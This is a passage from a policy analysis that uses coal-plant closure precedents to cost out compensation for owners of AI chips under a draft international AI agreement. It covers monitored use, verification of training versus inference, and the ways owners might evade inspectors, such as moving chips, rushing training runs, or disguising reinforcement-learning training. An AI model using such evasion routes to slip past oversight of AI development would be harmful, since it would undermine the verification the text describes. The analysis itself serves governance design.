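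The ministers who delayed closures in 2022 had good reasons. Gas was scarce, electricity was extremely expensive, and sticking to the published dates would have made both problems worse. The power to postpone a closure in an emergency is valuable. Germany's approach seems better than Belgium's because Germany kept old units in reserve, used them during the crisis and then closed them. A closure law could copy this by stating who may postpone a closure, for what reason and for how long.

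This argument is weaker for AI training. A coal plant that runs for an extra winter does one more winter's damage, while a large cluster could exceed the draft agreement's training limit within hours and produce a model that outlasts the emergency. If hospitals or businesses ran short of computing power, the government could let more chips run existing models without changing the training limit.

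### Training runs brought forward

No government has announced a closure date for AI chips, so the rest of this section is inference from coal, oil and pine trees.

Chip owners can't store computing time, just as power plants can't store electricity, but they can choose how to use it. A company that expects a ban on large training runs could finish its next model early by moving chips from customers and small experiments to training. If it raised the share of its chips doing large runs from a quarter to three-quarters, it could do three times as much of this training without buying more chips.

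The company might also gain more from hurrying than a mine owner would. A tonne of coal earns money once, but under the draft agreement a model finished just before the deadline could earn money for years without better competitors. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and the model would earn $300 million a year. If rivals would overtake it after one year, the run loses money. If an agreement holds them back for four years, the model is worth about $950 million at a discount rate of 10%, and the company has reason to start training at once.

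An early sign of such a rush would be companies offering customers less while their data centres use as much electricity as before. To stop it, the government needs a register of large clusters before the announcement, so that inspectors can start monitoring them that day. The government could also remove the reward for rushing by banning the sale of access to any large model whose training finished after the announcement.

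The residents of Boiling Spring Lakes began cutting down trees when they heard about the mapping, before any restriction applied to them. Chip owners might react similarly if a government starts by asking them what they have. The government would do better to start with the sales records of chip and server makers, because there are few of these companies and they already know who bought what. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favours following chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, and it lists chip tracking among the measures governments need to start early.

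### Chips bought for the compensation

Nobody can build a coal plant in the few weeks before a cut-off date, but anyone with money can buy chips. Suppose the government will pay $29,500 for each H100, its remaining value at August 2026 rents, and a used one costs $20,000. A trader who buys 10,000 of them and waits for the payment will make $95 million at the public's expense. A flat rate for each H100-equivalent would give traders another way to profit, because they would look for whichever old chips were cheapest for their computing power.

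Broken chips could be the most profitable ones to buy before the deadline, because the draft counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. That rule makes sense for security, since somebody might repair the chip, but compensation should cover only its scrap value.

The government should suspect such purchases if the prices of old or faulty chips suddenly rise, or if companies with no data centre start placing large orders. The remedy is **a cut-off date for eligible purchases** that falls before the announcement, for the same reasons as with power plants. Chips also need a rule that only those delivered by the cut-off date count, because buyers often order them long before delivery. Otherwise, companies could place huge orders on the last day and cancel them later. A buyer whose order falls through could claim the cancellation fee.

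Governments might also stockpile chips so that they have more if the agreement collapses. Scher and colleagues intend the draft's cap on chip production partly to prevent this, but the cap would start only when the agreement does, and the talks beforehand could take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START I nuclear treaty on and off for nine years.

### Chips that leave before inspectors arrive

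AI chips, unlike a coal plant, are easy to move before the closure date. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and two people can load it into a van. An owner who expects too little compensation might sell chips to a country that isn't joining the agreement, and a government that doesn't trust the others might want to hide some.

Scher and colleagues concede that bringing clusters under control in stages may give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres. They still think stages may be necessary, because inspectors can't be everywhere at once. As a precedent, they cite the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests but left out underground ones, which were hard to detect.

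The draft's main protection is that owners would need the technical body's permission for every transfer of chips. The country would have to give at least 14 days' notice, and inspectors could watch the move. The register would list the chips in each covered cluster, with serial numbers where possible, and each country would have to update it every 90 days. Nobody could destroy a chip without supervision or sell its parts without permission.

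These rules work only if inspectors know what was there at the start. The first registers would not be due until day 120, so a chip that disappeared before then might never appear in one. This is another reason to compile a register from sales records before the announcement. Inspectors could then compare what manufacturers sold with what owners declare. Chip failures would explain only a small gap. At the rate that Delta's operators replaced their H100s, an owner of 100,000 would lose about 820 a year. An owner who reported 5,000 as broken should therefore have to produce them.

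### Paying only when the closure happens

A government that pays at the announcement risks paying for a closure that never happens. If it paid the €269 million for the thirty-year coal plant and a later government cancelled the closure, the owner would have both the money and the plant. The government can instead use **payment only on verified delivery**. The equivalent €599 million then falls due in ten years only if the plant closes, and an owner whose plant stays open is not paid, because it has lost nothing. Warning signs of a reversal include replacement capacity that is behind schedule and an owner who is still paying for major overhauls.

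For chips, inspectors would match each serial number to the register, test whether the chip works, and either confirm that it is in a declared facility or watch it being destroyed. The owner would receive any money due for a chip only after these checks. Traders with broken chips would get little, and owners who had secretly sold chips could not collect money for them.

Owners will reasonably object that this moves the risk to them, since many voters would accept a government breaking its promise once it had secured the closure. The government could reassure owners by depositing the money with a bank or an international body that must pay when inspectors certify the closure.

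Chips that are switched off but intact need a different arrangement, because their owner or a later government could turn them back on. The government could pay the owner monthly for as long as inspectors confirm that the chips are still off.

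## Combining immediate control, continued use and payment

In most closures so far, the owner could run the asset freely until the closure date and not at all afterwards. A government can instead set an earlier control date, from which inspectors monitor the asset and can stop forbidden uses. The owner of an AI cluster could then immediately lose the freedom to train large models but continue selling inference for years. Germany did something similar with eight lignite units, which it took off the market years before it closed them.

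### Germany's standby reserve

In 2015 the German government needed to cut electricity emissions to meet its 2020 target. It first planned a levy that would have let old coal plants keep running but charged them for emissions above a limit. It then dropped the levy in favour of a reserve based on proposals from the miners' union, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Climate levy*. The reserve paid plant owners instead of charging them.

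The eight units had a combined capacity of 2.7 gigawatts, about 13% of Germany's lignite capacity, according to Modern Power Systems' *Commission clears support for lignite closures in Germany*. They stopped selling electricity in stages between October 2016 and October 2019. Each unit then spent four years on standby before closing permanently, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Lignite closure*. During standby, the grid operators could call on the unit only as a last resort, and its owner had to be able to make it ready within ten days.

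Owners received the revenue they would have earned on the market, minus the running costs they saved. According to the law's explanatory notes, quoted in kleineAnfragen's *Braunkohlekraftwerk Buschhaus in der Sicherheitsreserve*, this stopped owners from earning more on standby than they would have by selling electricity. The payment also covered the cost of keeping the units ready. If a unit was not ready in time, the payment fell by a percentage or to zero, depending on the reason.

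The government expected to pay about €230 million a year for seven years, or €1.61 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire. *Wie Braunkohle staatlich gefördert wird* (Schrems and Warneke, 2023) puts the total at €1.65 billion. That is about €611,000 per megawatt, roughly twice what RWE later got for closing its other lignite plants, even though the reserve units were 42 years old on average.

Critics doubted from the start that Germany needed the reserve. ICIS's *Doubts mount over legality of Germany's proposed power reserve* (2015) cites energy experts who thought the market already had enough capacity, which would make the scheme "in essence just a payment to power plant operators". Germany also chose the plants without a tender (Raus, *EU gives green light to German 2.7GW lignite power reserve*, 2016). In *Are RWE's lignite plants set for a taxpayer bail-out?*, E3G points out that RWE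 had kept old lignite plants open while shutting more than 3.7 gigawatts of cleaner gas plants, and suspects that the company was holding out for a payment.

The government told parliament that nobody had called on the reserve by February 2018 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Verfügbarkeit der Kohlekraftwerke in der Sicherheitsbereitschaft (Kohlereserve)*, 2018). Green members of parliament doubted that one of the units, Buschhaus, could start in time. They noted that about half the weight of its lignite was water, which could freeze in the railway wagons, and that the plant would need some 240 wagonloads a day (Krischer, Baerbock and colleagues, *Verfügbarkeit der Kohlekraftwerke in der Sicherheitsbereitschaft (Kohlereserve)*, 2018). The government replied that the owners had promised the unit could start in time.

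Schrems and Warneke object that most of the money covered lost profits, so the public got no service for it. That objection seems a little unfair, since the main purpose was to stop the plants burning lignite, which the scheme did. But Germany probably paid too much. Clean Energy Wire reports an expected saving of 11 to 12.5 million tonnes of CO2 in 2020. If the units saved as much in each of their four years on standby, Germany paid about €33 to €38 per tonne, several times the price of a European carbon allowance when the scheme began.

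The reserve proved useful during the 2022 gas shortage, which nobody had planned for. Three units had already closed for good, but the other five returned to the market. EuPC's *State aid* (2022) describes a €450 million budget for preparing them, which Germany would offset against any profit they made. The last of the five closed on 31 March 2024.

Germany paid owners to keep these plants ready to restart because the grid might need them. With AI chips, however, the restart is the danger, and a cluster can restart in hours.

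### Four schedules for AI chips

The simplest schedule is immediate shutdown, in which the control date and the closure date are both day 1. The owner switches the chips off and the government pays their full remaining value. Nobody can train a dangerous model on the chips, but customers lose the existing models that ran on them.

With long notice and no monitoring, both dates are months away. The owner earns back part of the value, and the government pays the rest at the end. Coal phase-outs mostly worked this way, and the lack of monitoring inside the plants did little harm because everyone knew what the plants were doing.

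Under monitored use, control starts on day 1 and there is no fixed closure date. The owner keeps the chips and sells inference, and the government pays only for income the owner loses because of the ban on large training runs. The draft AI agreement comes closest to this schedule.

A government can also treat owners differently by size. Scher and colleagues would let data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, provided they can be made secure, and would move clusters below 1,000 into a manageable number of larger sites. The main reason is that fewer sites need fewer inspectors. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and a government could easily do the same for a few hundred large data centres, but not for every university department with a rack of chips.

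### A cluster worth $2 billion

Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents has a remaining value of $2 billion, or $20,000 a chip, which is close to the earlier estimate for an H100 that has a customer 80% of the time. As in the earlier example with falling profits, the chips have four years left, the discount rate is 10% and profit falls at a rate of 30% a year. The cluster's profit then starts at about $1 billion a year.

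| Schedule | Control date | Closure date | Cash due, valued on day 1 | Unmonitored FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown | Day 1 | Day 1 | $2.0bn | None |
| 120 days' notice | Day 120 | Day 120 | $1.7bn | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 20 months' notice | Month 20 | Month 20 | $0.8bn | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Monitored use | Day 1 | Only if monitoring fails | $0.4bn | None, if monitoring works |

If the government paid on the closure date, interest would raise the two payments for notice to about $1.75 billion and $0.92 billion.

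Twenty months' notice saves the government $1.2 billion compared with immediate shutdown, but it also lets the owner perform enough operations for 52 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each a hundred times the draft's limit. The government would therefore save about $23 million for every such run it allowed. Long notice has much the same effect as selling permission for these runs at that price and leaving them unobserved, which a government would be very unlikely to do openly.

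The $0.4 billion for monitored use depends on an assumption about lost training income. Suppose that large training runs would have taken up 40% of the chips' time, and that selling inference in those hours brings in half as much profit. The loss is then

$2 billion × 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = $400 million

The government would owe nothing if inference customers replaced all of the lost profit, and $800 million, about the same as after 20 months' notice, if they replaced none of it. Monitoring might also slow the chips down, which would add $160 million to the compensation if it took away a tenth of the remaining profit. Monitored use costs less than 20 months' notice as long as the restrictions take away less than 39% of the cluster's value.

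A rental company would probably lose less than that, because it charges the same hourly price whether its customer is training a model or running one. It would lose money only if the chips went unrented or the price fell. If every training cluster switched to inference at once and rents halved, as in the earlier example, the company would lose $1.5 billion. Lawmakers would have to decide whether compensation covers such a fall.

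A leading AI developer would lose much more than the income from its chips, because its investors are funding models it could no longer build. Governments are unlikely to compensate a company for the expected value of those models. The payment for lost training use should instead cover what the chips would have earned on the rental market, which is much easier to measure.

### Buying or moving small clusters

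Scher and colleagues suggest two kinds of offer for small owners. The government could buy their chips and put them in a monitored facility, or the owners could retain ownership, house the chips there and use them remotely, perhaps with subsidised electricity as an inducement. They expect these offers to be most useful for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which are the hardest to find by other means, and think voluntary offers could bring a large share of the chips into monitored facilities.

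Buying 100 H100s from a university at $20,000 a chip would cost the government $2 million. The government could then earn much of this back by renting the chips out for inference, so a buyout would cost the public far less than paying an owner to switch chips off. A university that no longer wanted to run a server room might be glad to sell.

If the university kept its chips and moved them, it might lose four weeks of use, worth about $800 a chip, and would also face transport costs and some inconvenience. Electricity for one H100 and its share of the cooling costs about $1,050 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Free electricity for four years is therefore worth about $3,500 a chip today, which should comfortably cover the move but would fall far short of covering a shutdown.

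For the cluster of 100,000 chips, free electricity over four years would be worth about $350 million, which would cover most of the $400 million in lost training income. The owner would receive it only while the chips were running under inspection, and so would have a reason to cooperate. But free electricity would subsidize inefficient chips more than efficient ones, so a fixed payment per unit of computing capacity would be better for large sites.

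Moving chips also takes space. If a million chips worldwide sat in clusters small enough to move, they would need about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and the receiving sites would not have that much spare during a shortage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding large data centres might take days or weeks, but that bringing chips together could take longer because room for them may have to be built first. The control date for small clusters should therefore be the day inspectors seal or disconnect the chips, and owners should be paid for the wait.

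### The bill for the world's chips

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If each were worth $20,000, immediate shutdown would cost about $400 billion. Closure after 20 months would cost about $160 billion, and monitored use about $80 billion.

These totals are much less reliable than the figures for one cluster. Chips differ in age and type, companies install new ones every month, and nobody knows what price the whole stock would fetch. The assumption that large training runs take up 40% of the time suits a cluster at a leading developer, but many other chips have never been used in such a run. The $80 billion figure could therefore easily be too high. It could also be far too low if the government paid for a general fall in rents as well.

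The totals also depend on governments knowing whom to pay. Epoch AI identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and at $20,000 per chip they would account for about $67 billion of the cost of immediate shutdown. Some of those owners will probably come forward only if the offer is good.

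Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. On the same rough figures, they would receive about $280 billion for an immediate shutdown, compared with $57 billion under monitored use. In the surveys by Arel-Bundock and Pelc, many respondents objected to paying a coal industry to give up something harmful. Paying $280 billion to some of the world's richest companies would surely be even less popular.

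### Telling inference from training

Monitored use is cheap only if inspectors can tell inference from training. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than inference did, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider limiting those connections promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors could install such limits with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing the company's code.

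This would stop anyone from using 100,000 chips as a single machine, but it would not enforce the draft's limits. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a group of 128 H100s working alone would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and would reach the lower limit for further training of an existing model in nine days. A group of 16 would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a trillion-parameter model would fill most of its 1,280 gigabytes of memory even at 8-bit precision. Groups that small might serve the largest models poorly, and the owner would want compensation for that too.

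Inspectors could also keep accounts of how the chips are used. The owner would declare what each chip did and when, inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to check the declarations, and the owner would then have to show that too few hours were left over for a forbidden run. This is difficult because the forbidden run is so small. The cluster of 100,000 chips has 288 million chip-hours in 120 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 of them, or 0.1%. Accounts that covered 99% of the hours would leave enough for ten such runs, but only a tenth of what a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs, so even imperfect accounts could rule out a repeat of the largest known training runs.

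Rerunning work is also difficult because both sides must trust the computers that do the checking, and the work may contain trade secrets or customers' private data. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors would struggle to classify work from outside signs such as power use if a government were trying to deceive them. They conclude that most verification methods still need years of research. One exception may be a secure processor that monitors an AI chip and destroys its own secrets if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

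Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. A model in this stage of training spends much of its time producing answers, which looks like inference, and its weights are updated only occasionally. The draft counts this stage as training, but inspectors who rely on traffic between chips might not notice it.

Monitoring could still work. On day 1, inspectors could use crude measures, such as unplugging the fast links between groups of chips, and relax them as they learned more. Companies that expect an agreement could install cameras and connection limits beforehand, so that inspectors would only have to check them. But governments have never tried to verify how AI chips are used when the owner is determined to cheat, and they should plan for the possibility that monitoring fails.

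### If monitoring fails

The draft requires chips to be powered off whenever inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing. The government would then owe most of the compensation that monitored use was supposed to avoid. If inspectors switched off the $2 billion cluster after a year, its chips would still be worth about $1.3 billion, and the government would owe that amount plus a year's payments for lost training.

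Even so, the risk may be worth taking. Suppose monitoring might fail after a year but otherwise works for as long as the chips last. Monitored use then costs less on average than 20 months' notice unless the chance of failure is above about 40%. Long notice also leaves the cluster unmonitored for all 20 months. A finance ministry should still set aside money for the larger bill in case monitoring fails, because a government that hasn't budgeted for a shutdown will be tempted to accept weak monitoring.

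A generous payment for power-off can also give owners a reason to want inspectors to lose confidence. If rents fell sharply, the chips might be worth much less than the $1.3 billion the government had promised. The rules for the German reserve suggest a remedy, because they tied the size of any payment cut to the reason a unit wasn't ready. The government could pay in full when a verification method fails for every chip of a certain type, and pay less or nothing when one owner's records are inconsistent.

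The chips could be turned back on under secure remote monitoring, but developing it could take most of their earning life. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could then fit existing chips with it in one to two years, if inspectors already know where the chips are. If the owner gets the chips back after two years, the government would owe about $1.4 billion of the original $2 billion. With that much owed, the government might do better to buy the chips and destroy them, since keeping them would save little and it would have to guard them in the meantime.

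### When inference is the danger

Everything so far assumes that running existing models is safe, as Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025. METR's tentative finding about AI assistance at Anthropic suggests this assumption is now weaker. Scher and colleagues also warn that it is much harder to check that a model isn't doing dangerous AI research than to check that nobody is creating a new model.

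The draft bans much of this research, no matter who does it. It relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce the ban, partly because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. That was a reasonable argument when people did the research. If a model can do most of the research, inspectors also have to keep track of anyone who can instruct it.

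The owner could be required to check who its customers are and what they want the model for. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare require computing providers to identify their customers, but the draft by Scher and colleagues isn't one of those two. AI companies already scan requests for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon, and they could also scan for forbidden AI research. But research on algorithms looks a lot like ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

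Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, inside a secure data centre and monitoring everything the model does there. They also think developers could probably train today's models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement, with a few years of work. Neither measure helps much with models that anyone can already download.

These rules would change the payment little, because a developer that can no longer use its own chips for research can sell the time to ordinary customers and so loses little rental income. The cost rises steeply only if existing models become so dangerous that inspectors have to stop most inference. In that case, monitored use becomes an immediate shutdown, and the government owes close to the full value.

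### Who pays

Under the draft, the United States and China would initially fund the coalition's regular budget. Presumably, that budget would pay for inspectors, and each government would compensate the owners on its own territory. If payments for monitored use were divided in proportion to the computing power delivered to each country since 2022, the United States would pay about 72%, or $58 billion of the $80 billion. China would pay about $8 billion, and countries with hardly any chips would get the same protection while paying almost nothing. American negotiators could reasonably ask other countries to contribute.

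Germany paid for its standby reserve through grid fees instead of the government budget. The fees rose by about 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour, so most customers probably never noticed. That made the scheme easier to pass but not obviously fairer. Industrial customers were partly exempt, and when members of parliament asked how much of the cost fell on households, the government said it could not tell. Schrems and Warneke count the payments as an off-budget subsidy.

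The nearest equivalent for chips would be a levy on inference. The case for it is better because owners who may still run their chips could profit from the draft's limits on new ones, and the levy would make those who gained from the agreement compensate those who lost. At $10,000 a chip less 20%, owners would earn about $160 billion from the world's stock in the first year of monitored use, and a 5% levy would raise $8 billion. If a million chips had to be bought out at $20,000 each, a few years of the levy would cover most of the $20 billion cost.

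Owners might pass part of the levy on to customers, but probably not much. When chips are scarce, customers already pay as much as they are willing to, and a tax on the owners' profit doesn't make them willing to pay more.

### Paying less for delay

An owner who expects a better offer later has a reason to wait. Germany dealt with this in its hard-coal auctions by lowering the maximum payment each year, and a government buying chips could lower its offer every month. The offer has to fall faster than the chips lose value, because the owner keeps earning money from them while waiting.

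A chip worth $20,000 on day 1 would be worth about $17,500 on day 120. If the offer had fallen only to $17,500 by then, the owner would have lost nothing by waiting. If it had fallen to $16,000, the owner would be about $1,400 worse off in today's money, even counting four months of profit. This modest penalty should be enough to persuade an owner who was going to sell anyway not to wait.

The price paid for the chips should stop falling once the owner has declared them and offered to hand them over. Under the draft's timetable, inspectors would not reach some small clusters until the second year, and a university with such a cluster should not be paid less because of the inspectors' delay.

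Payments for monitored use should be monthly. On the assumptions above, the owner of 100,000 chips would receive about $17 million in the first month and about $12 million a month a year later. The government could stop paying if the owner obstructed an inspection, and it would not have to recover money if it later switched the chips off. The government should set the payment schedule in advance, based on market rents. If it instead made up the difference between each owner's old and new income, owners would have little reason to look for inference customers.

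The government also has to pay quickly. Buschhaus went on standby in October 2016, but the German regulator did not set its payment until May 2018, 19 months later. In the meantime, the owner received provisional payments, with any excess to be returned to electricity customers. That delay is short for a power plant, but it is more than a third of the time these chips are assumed to earn money. A small cloud company that waited that long for payment could go bankrupt, so provisional payments matter more for chips than they did for lignite.

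### Lenders' claims on the chips

Some owners have borrowed against their chips, and the lender can usually seize them if the owner stops paying. Suppose a bank has lent $1.5 billion against the $2 billion cluster. If the government buys the chips, it should pay the bank $1.5 billion to give up its claim and pay the owner the remaining $500 million. If it paid the owner the full $2 billion, the bank could still have a right to the chips.

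Monitored use complicates the loan more, because the loan stays in place while the chips lose value. Without training income, the chips would be worth $1.6 billion, enough to cover the loan. If monitoring also slowed them, they would be worth only $1.44 billion, and the bank might demand early repayment even though the owner had done nothing wrong. The monthly payments make up the difference, so the law should extend the bank's claim to them. It should also say that admitting inspectors or moving chips to a declared site does not break a loan contract, because many contracts probably forbid moving the equipment without the lender's consent.

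Lenders will also have to accept limits on seizing and reselling the chips. A bank that seized 100,000 chips and sold them abroad would undo the arrangement, so any buyer would have to be in a country that has joined the agreement and keep the chips under inspection. These conditions would lower the resale price, so banks will ask for compensation. The government should pay for losses caused by the restriction, but not for losses from a bad loan. For example, if the bank had lent $2.3 billion against the same cluster, it would have been short by $300 million before anyone proposed closing it.
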